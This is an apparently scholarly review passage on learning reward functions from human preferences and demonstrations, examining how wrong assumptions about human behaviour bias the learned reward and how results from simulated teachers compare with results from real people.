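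A simulation can still reveal an offset if the teacher breaks one of the learner's other assumptions. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a simulated human whose true reward is not a weighted sum of features. A learner that modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, using the best of three ways of choosing questions, needed an estimated 413 questions to bring its error in predicting preferences down to 10%. A learner restricted to weighted sums chose its questions in the same way, but its error levelled off above 10%, and further questions did not remove this offset.

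The experiment revealed the offset because the true reward lay outside what the weighted-sum learner could represent. The remedy it suggested, a more flexible reward function, worked because the fault was in the reward's form. With the forgetful teacher, the fault is in the response rule, so a more flexible reward function doesn't help. The premise therefore needs a qualification, since a test removes the offset caused by each assumption that the teacher and the learner share, and removes every offset only when they share all of them.

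Comparing several methods on one teacher does not avoid the problem. If the teacher matches one method's human model, the test favours that method, because it has no offset and its competitors may have one. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, RtRegression went from first place to last once the simulated response times no longer followed the curve it assumed.

### Questions chosen by the learner's own model

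Many learners choose their own questions, often by information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes this method as balancing the information in a correct answer against the person's ability to answer confidently. The learner can't observe that ability, so it calculates it from its human model. In the example, a learner that already had the right weights would expect answers to clearance questions to be 88% reliable, but the forgetful teacher's answers are only 69% reliable.

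If the human model is correct and the questions can identify the reward, the choice of questions affects only how quickly the learner finds the true reward. If the model is wrong, the choice also affects which reward the learner infers, because the learner minimises the divergence between the human's actual answer probabilities and the model's, averaged over the questions it asked.

Adding trade-off questions can move the learned weights closer to the truth or further from it. For the forgetful teacher, they moved the weights a little closer. Another teacher might overlook clearance half the time, but only when the clips also differ in speed. This is plausible because a difference in speed is easy to see and could distract from everything else. This teacher answers both kinds of single-feature question exactly as the human model predicts, so a learner that asks only those recovers the true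 weights, (1, 2). On the trade-off question, the teacher still picks each clip half the time, whereas the human model with those weights predicts 26.9% for the faster one, so adding that question would move the learned weights away from the truth.

A learner that maximises information gain will ask the trade-off question often, because in its model the answer depends on both weights and is hard to predict. If a third of its questions are trade-off questions and the rest are split equally between speed and clearance, it settles on weights of about 1.31 for speed and 1.54 for clearance. The clearance weight is then only 1.2 times the speed weight, an error caused entirely by how the learner chooses its questions. With these weights, the robot will give up a unit of clearance for one and a half units of speed, which the person would refuse.

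*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect in general. Its simplest case is a learner that fits a straight line to data from a curve. For a straight line, the most informative measurements are at the two ends of the range. A line through the ends of a curve misses the middle, whereas random measurements would at least give a line that compromises between the ends and the middle. The learner also can't correct itself, because in this kind of problem its choice of measurements depends only on the assumed model and the starting beliefs, not on earlier results.

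They also simulated a preference-learning task with 200 gambles. In each question, the simulated person accepts or declines a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. When the simulated person followed the same theory, the learner reached accurate predictions faster with questions chosen to be informative than with random ones, and both methods ended up with nearly the best possible score.

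In the next simulation, the person followed cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model that describes people's choices between gambles better than the learner's theory does. Sloman and colleagues set its parameters so that no version of the learner's theory could match it. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each, the learner that chose its questions made systematically worse predictions across the 200 gambles than the one that asked at random. The disadvantage generally grew with the distance between the two theories, although the relationship was weaker than in the line-fitting experiments.

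The experiment has two simulated people choose between gambles rather than robot movements. It measures how well the learner predicts their choices, not how well it recovers what they value. But it shows that the ranking of two methods can reverse when only the teacher's response rule changes. So if information gain does better with a teacher that matches the learner's human model, that does not establish that it will do better with people.

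Published comparisons of question-choosing methods often rely on simulated answers. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) reports that information gain learned faster than volume removal in all its environments and led to fewer wrong answers, but simulated users gave the answers, including the wrong ones. Part of the advantage may come from volume removal's tendency to choose identical clips, which does not depend on the errors people make. The rest of the advantage could be larger or smaller with real people.

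Ellis and colleagues' method has a different weakness. They steer the candidate rewards towards agreement because they expect the learner to give high probability to the candidate that best matches the true reward. When the human model is wrong, the learner gives high probability to the candidate that best predicts the answers, which may be a different one. After thousands of answers from the forgetful teacher, the candidates would agree almost perfectly that speed matters more than clearance, and by Ellis and colleagues' criterion the learner would have little left to ask.

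Sloman and colleagues found that the learner does better if it assumes noisier answers. In the line-fitting experiments, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise eliminated the disadvantage of choosing questions. The improvement was almost the same when they repeated the experiment with the questions chosen under the lower noise setting, so it came from less confident predictions, not better questions. For a reward learner, assuming noisier answers means lowering β, which helps only if something, such as a fixed maximum, stops the weights from growing to compensate.

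They also suggest adding some exploratory questions that the learner would not have chosen itself. These protect against a wrong human model but slow learning if the model is right. With a matched teacher the model is always right, so a test of this kind would show the slower learning but never the protection.

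## What goes wrong when the teacher departs from the learner's model

To measure how much a wrong human model harms learning, an experimenter has to set the teacher's response rule and the learner's human model separately and test different combinations. Much of this work dates from 2019 to 2022 and comes from the group of Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the experiments use small simulated worlds, where the learner's beliefs can be computed exactly, so approximation error doesn't affect the results.

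### Biases in planning

A demonstration is a series of decisions, so the learner has to assume something about how people plan. The standard account of planning uses the Bellman update. It gives each situation s a value V(s), the total reward that a person can expect from there on. It starts from a rough guess and applies the same formula again and again until the values stop changing:

V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

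Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, and r is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. A perfectly rational person knows the correct probabilities and always takes the action with the highest sum.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of biased people by changing one part of this formula at a time. One parameter sets the strength of each bias.

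| Part of the update | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Boltzmann | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Thinks that outcomes are more predictable than they are |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Becomes less sensitive as gains and losses grow, and weighs losses differently from gains |
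| Sum of present and future | Extremal | Cares about the best single moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | Uses a γ that is too low |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Plans only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Discounts steeply in the near future and gently in the far future |

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the rewards were unknown and could each take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it ended up giving to the true reward, so lower is better. If all candidates start out equally likely, a learner that watches nothing scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

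At first, Chan and colleagues gave the learner the person's bias and its exact strength, so the test was matched. Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person, whom Chan and colleagues had expected to be the easiest to learn from. A rational person can be harder to learn from because they often do the same thing under many different rewards. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, and the learner gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them and otherwise merged, so the learner gained 0.70.

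The researchers then made the learner assume Boltzmann choice with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias. The learner did far worse, and the loss from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences in performance between biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the person and keep its starting probabilities.

An invented example, based on one of their grid worlds, shows how watching someone can make a learner's beliefs less accurate. A person can walk to a nearby reward worth 1 or to a distant one worth 4, but plans only four steps ahead, and the distant reward is six steps away. The learner starts out thinking the distant reward is equally likely to be worth 4 or 1 to this person. With β = 1 and no discounting, its Boltzmann model gives a 4.7% chance of walking to the nearby reward if the distant one is worth 4, and 50% if it is worth 1. When the person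 makes the short trip once, the learner's probability that the distant reward is worth 4 falls from 50% to 9%. After a second short trip, it is below 1%. A learner that modeled the short horizon would expect the short trip in either case, so its probability would stay at 50%.

No one can model a person's biases perfectly, so Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases it still did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann choice. A learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other, for example by assuming a low γ when the person had a short horizon, also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice.

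This is good news for anyone trying to model people, but the simulated people were easy cases. Each had only one bias, drawn from the same list of formulas the learner used. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people show a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. The case where one kind of short-sightedness was mistaken for another comes closest to testing a bias nobody anticipated, but the two kinds are closely related.

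A practical learner would also have to find out which bias the person has. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from data in 2019 and gained very little over assuming Boltzmann choice. They attributed this to the neural network they used to approximate the person's planning, which was less reliable than exact planning. The large gap that Chan and colleagues measured is therefore an estimate of the most a better human model could gain, not of what existing methods gain.

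### The options a person considered

A learner can have the right formula for how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

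The experiments measured the damage in four grid worlds with patches of lava. The learner was given the reward for reaching the goal and had to infer the simulated person's rewards for lava and for each extra step. The simulated person chose the best path from their own set of options, and the learner interpreted that choice as a Boltzmann choice from a different set. The score was regret, the amount of true reward the learner lost compared with one given the person's real options. Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes helps by luck.

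| Options the learner assumes, compared with the person's real ones | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Yes | 0.04 |
| More | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| More | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

Each mean covers 24 cases. The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change the robot's behaviour. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the learner assumed were available. In one case, the person had only two bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed that shorter and cleaner paths had also been available, so it inferred that the person wanted long paths through lava.

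Freedman and colleagues drew most of these sets at random, but they based one on a plausible human habit. In a fifth grid world, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because in ordinary language a goal is where you stop. This ruled out the only path that avoided the lava, and the learner misread the result, which led to a regret of 0.67.

They suggest that designers err towards assuming a large set of options. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) cites their work and recommends the opposite. Its example is a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick to carry a cup of coffee and can't help spilling some.

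In an invented example, a person's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. The learner considers two possible rewards, the share of coffee kept and the share spilled. It starts with even odds and uses β = 5. If it assumes that the person could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, it assigns a 92% probability to the person wanting to spill the coffee. If it assumes that the only alternative was to spill everything, it assigns a 78% probability to the person wanting to keep it. If it assumes that the person had no alternative, it stays at 50%.

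Jonnavittula and Losey prove the general case for a perfectly rational person. At worst, a learner that assumes the person has more options than they really do becomes certain of a wrong reward, while one that assumes too few options learns nothing.

The two recommendations conflict less than they first appear to. Freedman and colleagues' case for a large set relies partly on situations where the person could have chosen the best option, and there the extra options did no harm on average. With the joystick, the person can't reach the best option. The fourth row of the table covers this case, and the average harm from assuming extra options was 0.23. Which recommendation is better therefore depends on how capable the person is, which the robot usually doesn't know either.

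The findings on confidence also conflict. Jonnavittula and Losey find that assuming too many options makes the learner overconfident, while in Freedman and colleagues' experiments it tended to make the learner less confident. If people choose perfectly, an extra option can only rule out rewards, so it can only make the learner more certain. If they choose noisily, it can shift the learner's beliefs either way. But Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations included noisy people too, so the conflict probably comes from the particular worlds and sets of options.

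Jonnavittula and Losey also tested their idea with ten students, who used a joystick to give a robot arm three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. Their learner compared each demonstration with versions the same person could plausibly have produced, which were noisier, used fewer joystick inputs or had steadier inputs. It estimated the reward more accurately than a learner that assumed any movement was possible, and its robot behaved better. This is stronger evidence than the simulations because real people gave the demonstrations. However, the researchers had designed every task to be very hard to demonstrate well. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. With skilled demonstrators and a better interface, the learner that assumed any movement was possible might have been the more accurate one.

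### People who know that they are teaching

People may also act differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who does the task well, from a pedagogic one, who chooses actions that teach the robot. The robot can assume it is learning from either kind of person.

Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third, while one that assumes a pedagogic person lowers it to zero. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the robot that assumed a pedagogic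 person is now certain of the wrong answer.

Milli and Dragan prove that this pattern holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. The pairs rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. pedagogic person, robot that assumes a pedagogic person
2. pedagogic person, robot that assumes a literal person
3. literal person, robot that assumes a literal person
4. literal person, robot that assumes a pedagogic person

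The ranking follows because each robot responds in the best possible way to the person it assumes, which puts the first pair above the second and the third above the fourth. The second pair ranks above the third because a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal-minded robot as a literal person would. Ties are possible at every step. Literal interpretation is therefore the safer assumption if you don't know which kind of person you have, but a robot that correctly expects teaching still ranks highest.

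They tested the ranking on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group learned that somebody would watch their demonstration and then play a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Participants in the second group more often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

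When programs simulated both kinds of person, the robot that expected teaching did best with the pedagogic people, as the theory predicts. With real demonstrations, the literal-minded robot identified the reward more often than the robot that expected teaching, even when people were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but the large advantage that the simulation had predicted for the robot that expected teaching did not appear. The other part of the theory held up, because the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal-minded robot did with people who were teaching.

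The robot that expected teaching used a human model whose parameters Ho and colleagues had chosen to match these kinds of demonstrations. This model predicted the teaching group's behaviour better than the literal model did. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group hadn't been teaching, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the group. When they simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal-minded robot's accuracy hardly changed. But 90% was still higher than the literal-minded robot's accuracy, so the mixture explains only part of the reversal. The rest must come from some other difference between real people and the model, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

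They then looked for the explanation in the human model itself, and proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward. Their proof is a small example with two possible rewards and three possible actions. Each reward has one action that occurs only under that reward, and the third action occurs under both. One human model matches the recorded frequencies exactly and makes the data four times as probable as a rival model does. Yet the rival gives a higher probability to the correct rewards, 0.148 against 0.125 over all nine observations. (The paper's own figure for the rival contains one factor of two thirds too many.)

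The example works because the learner has a second wrong assumption. It starts with even odds on the two rewards, although one is twice as common in the data, and the rival model's error happens to cancel this mistake. With the correct starting odds, the accurate model would do at least as well. So a better human model is sure to help only if the learner's other assumptions are right, which researchers can rarely guarantee.

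### Summed reward or regret

Comparisons seem simpler than demonstrations, since the options are in plain sight. The learner still has to assume what people look for in a clip, usually its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the clip's regret, which for a task without chance events is

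regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)],

where V is the value of a situation if the robot acts perfectly from there on. A clip made up only of the best moves has a regret of zero. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The summed reward favours the first car and regret favours the second.

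If a person judges by regret and the learner assumes summed reward, the learner can fit the person's choices perfectly and still learn the wrong reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal. Clip A shows two steps towards the goal and clip B two steps away from it. Both add up to −2, so under the true reward the summed-reward model predicts that the person picks each clip half the time. The regrets are 0 and 4, so a person who judges by regret with β = 1 picks A 98% of the time. The learner can match this rate exactly by making a step towards the goal worth two points more than a step away. That reward still sends the robot to the goal if the goal stays where it was. But if somebody moves the goal to the opposite side, the learned reward penalises exactly the steps that the robot should now take, whereas the true reward is still −1 for every step.

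Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better. They taught participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, in which a van earns 50 dollars at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and pays a little for each move. Removing participants who misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The participants knew the rewards, so the researchers could compute each model's predictions.

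The regret model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on answers it had not been fitted to, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's actual answer. The regret model is better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. This isn't surprising, because Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves are easy to spot and the best move is often hard to work out.

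Milli and Dragan's example shows that better prediction does not prove better inference, so the learned rewards are the more important test. Knox and colleagues split the answers into batches of different sizes, learned a reward from each and trained a robot on it. With about 181 answers or more, the regret model and the summed-reward model both always led to nearly optimal behaviour. With batches of about 18 to 91 answers, the regret model did so more often. So on this one task, assuming summed reward mainly increased the number of answers needed.

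However, that conclusion depends on the questions. Knox and colleagues had collected a second round of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, and without them the model produced behaviour worse than moving at random. Some of this weakness is unrelated to how people answer. Two clips of equal length gain equally if every reward rises by the same amount, so the summed-reward model cannot distinguish a cost of one point per step from a bonus of one point per step. The robot hurries to the goal if each step has a cost, but avoids the goal if each step earns a bonus, to keep collecting it.

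The study also included a simulation on 100 random versions of the game, in which each model learned from answers it had generated itself. The regret model performed best at every number of answers. Because each model's teacher matched its assumptions, this result shows that answers based on regret would be more informative if people gave them. The only evidence that people tend to answer this way comes from the 50 participants.

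### How much error a learner can tolerate

Real people fit none of these models exactly, so it matters how quickly the learned reward gets worse as the human model does. Hong and colleagues studied this question mathematically for demonstrations, citing the biases studied by Chan and colleagues as one reason. They measure the error of the human model by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, and the error of the reward by the squared distance between the learned and true parameters.

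#### The bad case

Their Theorem 2 covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any human model, any recorded data and any positive ε, however small, they can construct a person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε under every reward and in every situation. Yet the squared distance between the learned reward and the true one is more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the one that person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unlucky data.

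In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter, also between 0 and 1, describes the person's preference, and a higher parameter means that they prefer higher numbers. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that the parameter is near 1. But this person hugely overrates a tiny interval around the number 1 if their parameter is almost exactly 0, so the true parameter is near 0. The divergence between the person and the learner's model stays small because the person follows the model everywhere outside that interval.

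Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, and they are right. The construction places the bias exactly on the actions in the data. Although the recorded action has the highest probability density, the interval around it is so narrow that the person would almost never choose an action in it. If the learner collected fresh data, it would mostly see low numbers and correct its mistake. The theorem shows that a small divergence guarantees nothing about an arbitrary fixed dataset, but it does not show that people cause such errors.

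#### The good case

Theorem 3 gives the hopeful result:

average of ‖learned − true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

It uses the divergence only at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person actually visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further.

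With unlimited data, the bound follows from the loss formula for comparisons, in which the learner's loss is a fixed amount plus the divergence. At the true reward, the loss therefore exceeds its minimum by at most the divergence there. If the loss has a curvature of at least c, moving a distance d from its minimum raises it by at least (c/2) · d². So (c/2) · d² is at most the divergence, and multiplying by 2/c gives the theorem. Hong and colleagues impose the curvature condition on both the person's behaviour and the learner's human model, but only the condition on the model is needed here. This helps because a researcher can inspect the model but not the person.

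The forgetful teacher, who overlooks clearance half the time, illustrates the bound. At the true weights, its answers diverge from the Boltzmann model by an average of only 0.064 per question, but the curvature is also small. For a comparison, the curvature depends on m(1 − m), where m is the predicted probability of an answer, so it shrinks as answers become more predictable. It falls as low as 0.052 between the learned and the true clearance weight, so the bound allows an error of up to 1.56 in the weights. The actual error of 1.20 is within this limit, but it still reverses the order of the weights.

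The bound is on the squared error, so a researcher has to reduce the divergence to a quarter of its value to halve the guaranteed distance between the learned and the true reward.

#### Where the condition fails

Hong and colleagues give a simple case without log-concavity. In a three-by-three grid, moving up from the centre is the best action if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. When the learner sees the person move up, two separate ranges of rewards explain the move well. The loss then has two minima, and a small error in the human model can be enough to shift the learner's estimate from one to the other. Planning problems produce such cases easily, because as the reward in one place rises, a route can become worthwhile, then pointless, then worthwhile again. Neural-network rewards add a further difficulty. Two networks with very different parameters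 can compute the same reward, so the distance between their parameters is a poor measure of how much their rewards differ.

A small distance between the learned and the true reward does not guarantee good behaviour either. Hong and colleagues note that some environments magnify slight differences between the two, so they can't bound the robot's performance without knowing where it will work.

They also work out how particular biases affect the divergence. If a person has wrong beliefs about where actions lead, the divergence is at most

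2 · |A| · R_max / (1 − γ)² × (error in those beliefs),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. For a person who is too short-sighted, a similar formula contains the error in γ. Both show that the divergence vanishes along with the bias. As actual limits, though, they are far too loose. One of the paper's own test worlds has five actions, a reward of 3 for the goal and γ = 0.98. There, a total error of only 0.01 in the person's beliefs gives a limit of 750 on the divergence. The learner already knows that the reward it is looking for lies between 1 and 4, so this limit adds nothing unless c is well above 100.

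#### The simulated biases

The experiments are more encouraging than these limits. In three grid worlds, the robot could head for a goal of unknown worth or stop at a nearer place worth 1, with lava on the way and a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. One kind of simulated person underestimated the risk of slipping and another was too short-sighted, while the learner assumed neither bias. As each bias grew stronger, the error in the learned reward grew less than proportionally to the divergence between the simulated person and the learner's model, with no sudden jumps. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, where the simulated players either misjudged the strength of their thrusters or hadn't finished learning the game.

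These tests support the view that ordinary biases don't behave like the construction in Theorem 2. But in each test the learner had to find only one number, either the worth of the goal or the position of the landing pad. A bias could therefore make the estimate too high or too low, but it couldn't trade off one thing the person cares about against another, which is how the forgetful teacher misleads the learner.

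Chan and colleagues' results are consistent with the theorem. They assumed Boltzmann choice for simulated people with strong biases, so the divergence was probably large, and the theorem allows a large error in that case. Real people could resemble these strongly biased simulated people or Hong and colleagues' mildly biased ones, and neither simulation can show which.

Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that, under their conditions, refining the human model lowers the upper limit on the error in the learned reward. They conclude that the learned reward will steadily improve, but the error itself can rise for a while and still stay below that limit. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that this can happen with real people. Their robot that expected teaching had the model that predicted people better, but it was no better at working out what they wanted.

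Hong and colleagues warn that someone might apply the bound where its conditions don't hold and get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it". Estimating the divergence also requires data on real human behavior, so they built a demonstrator that imitates recorded human play.

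## How results from simulated teachers compare with results from people

Researchers can teach the same robot twice, once with a program and once with people, and compare the results. This is a more direct check than estimating how far a human model diverges from real behaviour. Christiano and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in their 2017 paper. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) report that the 2017 results with human feedback depended on the task, and that Christiano's team did not investigate why. Metcalf's team then ran a much larger comparison.

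### A crowd and an oracle on the same tasks

Metcalf and colleagues used a simulated two-legged robot with three tasks: standing, walking and running. The learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model and received 100 labelled pairs of clips in each of ten rounds between steps 10,000 and 190,000 of training, so each robot learned from 1,000 pairs. The robot then kept training on the learned reward until step 500,000, with no new labels.

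In one version, an oracle teacher labelled the pairs of clips according to the task's built-in reward. In the other, 50 people judged each pair after reading a description of the task. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. Altogether, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements.

The scores are normalised as in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, so a score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained directly on the built-in reward for the same number of steps. The table shows the average score before the questions stopped, after they stopped, and over all of training.

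| Task | Teacher | Steps 0–190,000 | Steps 190,000–500,000 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | People | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stand | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Walk | People | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Walk | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Run | People | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Run | Oracle | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

These results support the use of simulated teachers fairly well. Until the questions stopped, scores with the oracle and with people differed by no more than 0.02 in any task. A researcher who had used only the oracle would have correctly concluded that the method works and that running is the hardest task.

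But the same researcher would have been too optimistic about the finished robot. After the questions stopped, the oracle's score was about 14% higher than the crowd's in walking, 13% higher in running and 57% higher in standing. The gap is smaller in the averages over all steps, because they include the early period, when the two teachers led to nearly the same results. The researcher would also have been wrong about which task suits the method best, since standing had the highest score with the oracle but walking had the highest with people.

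Each result is an average of ten training runs, and the late gaps are larger than the typical variation between runs. But the ten runs probably share most of their human answers, because the crowd gave slightly fewer than the 300,000 judgements needed to label 200 pairs per round for one robot per task. The variation between runs is therefore weak evidence of how much the results would change with another crowd.

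#### Why the results diverged late

Metcalf and colleagues found that people agreed with one another more in the late rounds. Their measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The researchers suggest that people could no longer guide the robot well once every clip looked similar to the target behaviour, but in that case one would expect agreement to fall.

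Random mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, because a majority vote removes most of them. If each person independently picked the better clip only 60% of the time, a majority of 50 people would pick it about 90% of the time. The remaining difference between the crowd and the oracle is more likely to come from bias, meaning that people either made the same mistakes or shared an idea of the task that differed from the built-in reward.

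The timing has another possible explanation. The learned reward stopped changing after step 190,000, which left the robot 310,000 steps to exploit any errors in it. The crowd's reward may have contained those errors earlier, with little effect because the robot was still learning the basics. To distinguish this explanation from a decline in the quality of the answers, the researchers would have had to stop the questions at different points in training.

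#### Where people did better

After the first round of questions, robots that learned from people did better than those that learned from the oracle. At that stage the robot had only moved aimlessly, so Metcalf and colleagues could give the crowd and the oracle the same clips. After another 20,000 steps of training, the robots that learned from people scored 0.66 in standing, 0.87 in walking and 1.01 in running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 with the oracle.

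The researchers attribute this to ties. People often called two flailing robots equally good, whereas the oracle, which compares exact sums, never declared a tie in that round. It therefore gave the learner a firm preference even when the difference between the clips was tiny. A Boltzmann-rational teacher would have answered such questions almost at random, so people were closer to the learner's human model here than the oracle was.

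Keeping uncertain answers also helped in two of the three tasks. When the researchers trained only on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the walking score fell from 0.87 to 0.56 and the standing score from 0.66 to 0.55, while the running score rose slightly. Training on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave worse results than a random selection in all three tasks.

The early advantage did not last, and neither teacher was clearly better over the first 190,000 steps as a whole. But the early advantage does show that an oracle can underestimate what people would achieve, especially when a learner gets few answers and the clips are all poor.

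### Smaller gaps in later studies

In Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the learner needs only ten answers from the teacher. It uses a neural network pre-trained on videos of everyday human activity to match the clips the teacher has judged with thousands the teacher hasn't, then uses the matches to predict which of those the teacher would prefer. The robot then trains on a fixed collection of recorded movements without trying anything new.

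The researchers compared an oracle with human teachers on seven such collections. Three involve simulated one-legged and two-legged robots and use human answers from an earlier study. The other four involve a robot arm that opens a door or a drawer, slides a plate or sweeps a puck into a hole, and their questions were answered by four people without a background in robotics. The average score was 78.6 with the oracle and 75.5 with people.

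Both large drops came from the two-legged robot, whose score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one collection and from 66.3 to 59.4 on the other. Scores on the remaining five collections averaged 75.2 with the oracle and 75.6 with people. With only ten answers per collection, a few unusual ones could cause a drop of this size, so the result may reflect those particular answers more than people in general.

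The average also overstates the teacher's importance. Luu and colleagues trained robots on the same collections with every reward set to zero, and these still scored 54.2 on average because the training algorithm keeps the robot close to the recorded movements, many of which are good. The oracle's answers therefore added about 24.5 points, and people's answers added about 21.3. That is 13% less than the oracle's contribution, whereas the overall averages differ by only 4%. On the collection with the largest drop, robots scored 100.7 with zero rewards and 90.8 with human answers. Scores there varied by about seven points between runs, so this difference may be chance, but people's answers evidently didn't help.

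The oracle's answers were ineffective on one collection of recordings of the one-legged robot, even in large numbers and with every existing method the researchers tried. Using human answers instead, the researchers reached a score of 91.1, compared with 87.5 for a robot trained directly on the built-in reward. The seven-collection comparison leaves this case out, so it probably understates how well people do relative to the oracle.

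Kharyal and colleagues also found a small gap when they compared simulated ratings with human ones. Participants rated clips of a simulated two-jointed arm reaching for a target, and the learner used 100 ratings from each of seven people. Robots that learned from simulated ratings did slightly better than those that learned from human ratings.

Robots trained on human ratings had an average final return of −27.7, while the clips that people had rated averaged −13.3 (higher is better). If both figures are on the same scale, the trained robots were worse than the typical movement in the data. A small gap between two teachers would then be weak evidence that the teachers are similar, because neither produced a good robot.

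The participants were not typical users either. Seven of the eight had a background in computing, and three of them specialised in reinforcement learning. They may judge movements more as the designer of a reward function would.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested a learner that starts from a rough, hand-written reward and uses preferences only to correct it. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about a robot arm that opens a window. The learner did better than PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from the answers.

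This study can't measure the gap between people and a simulated teacher, because the researchers used the window task only with people. The interface also showed each clip's built-in reward above the clip, which the researchers describe as a soft reference. A volunteer who always chose the clip with the higher number would have given the same answers as an oracle. Volunteers could therefore see the oracle's answer, though they were free to disagree with it.

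PEBBLE probably did poorly with people more because it received few answers than because the answers were poor. In Cao and colleagues' simulations of other arm tasks, its success rate also fell below 60% when a program gave it only five answers every 5,000 steps, or 500 in total. The learner with a rough reward stayed above 85% in most versions.

The same paper reports success rates of 95% to 100% on a physical robot arm, but a program answered all the questions during training. A test on a real robot checks only whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the physical world, though readers could mistake it for a test with real people.

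### What the gap contains

A learner can score higher with an oracle than with people for several reasons. People make random mistakes, which the oracle never does. They also make systematic mistakes, and they may want something other than what the built-in reward describes. The gap between the scores doesn't show how much each contributes.

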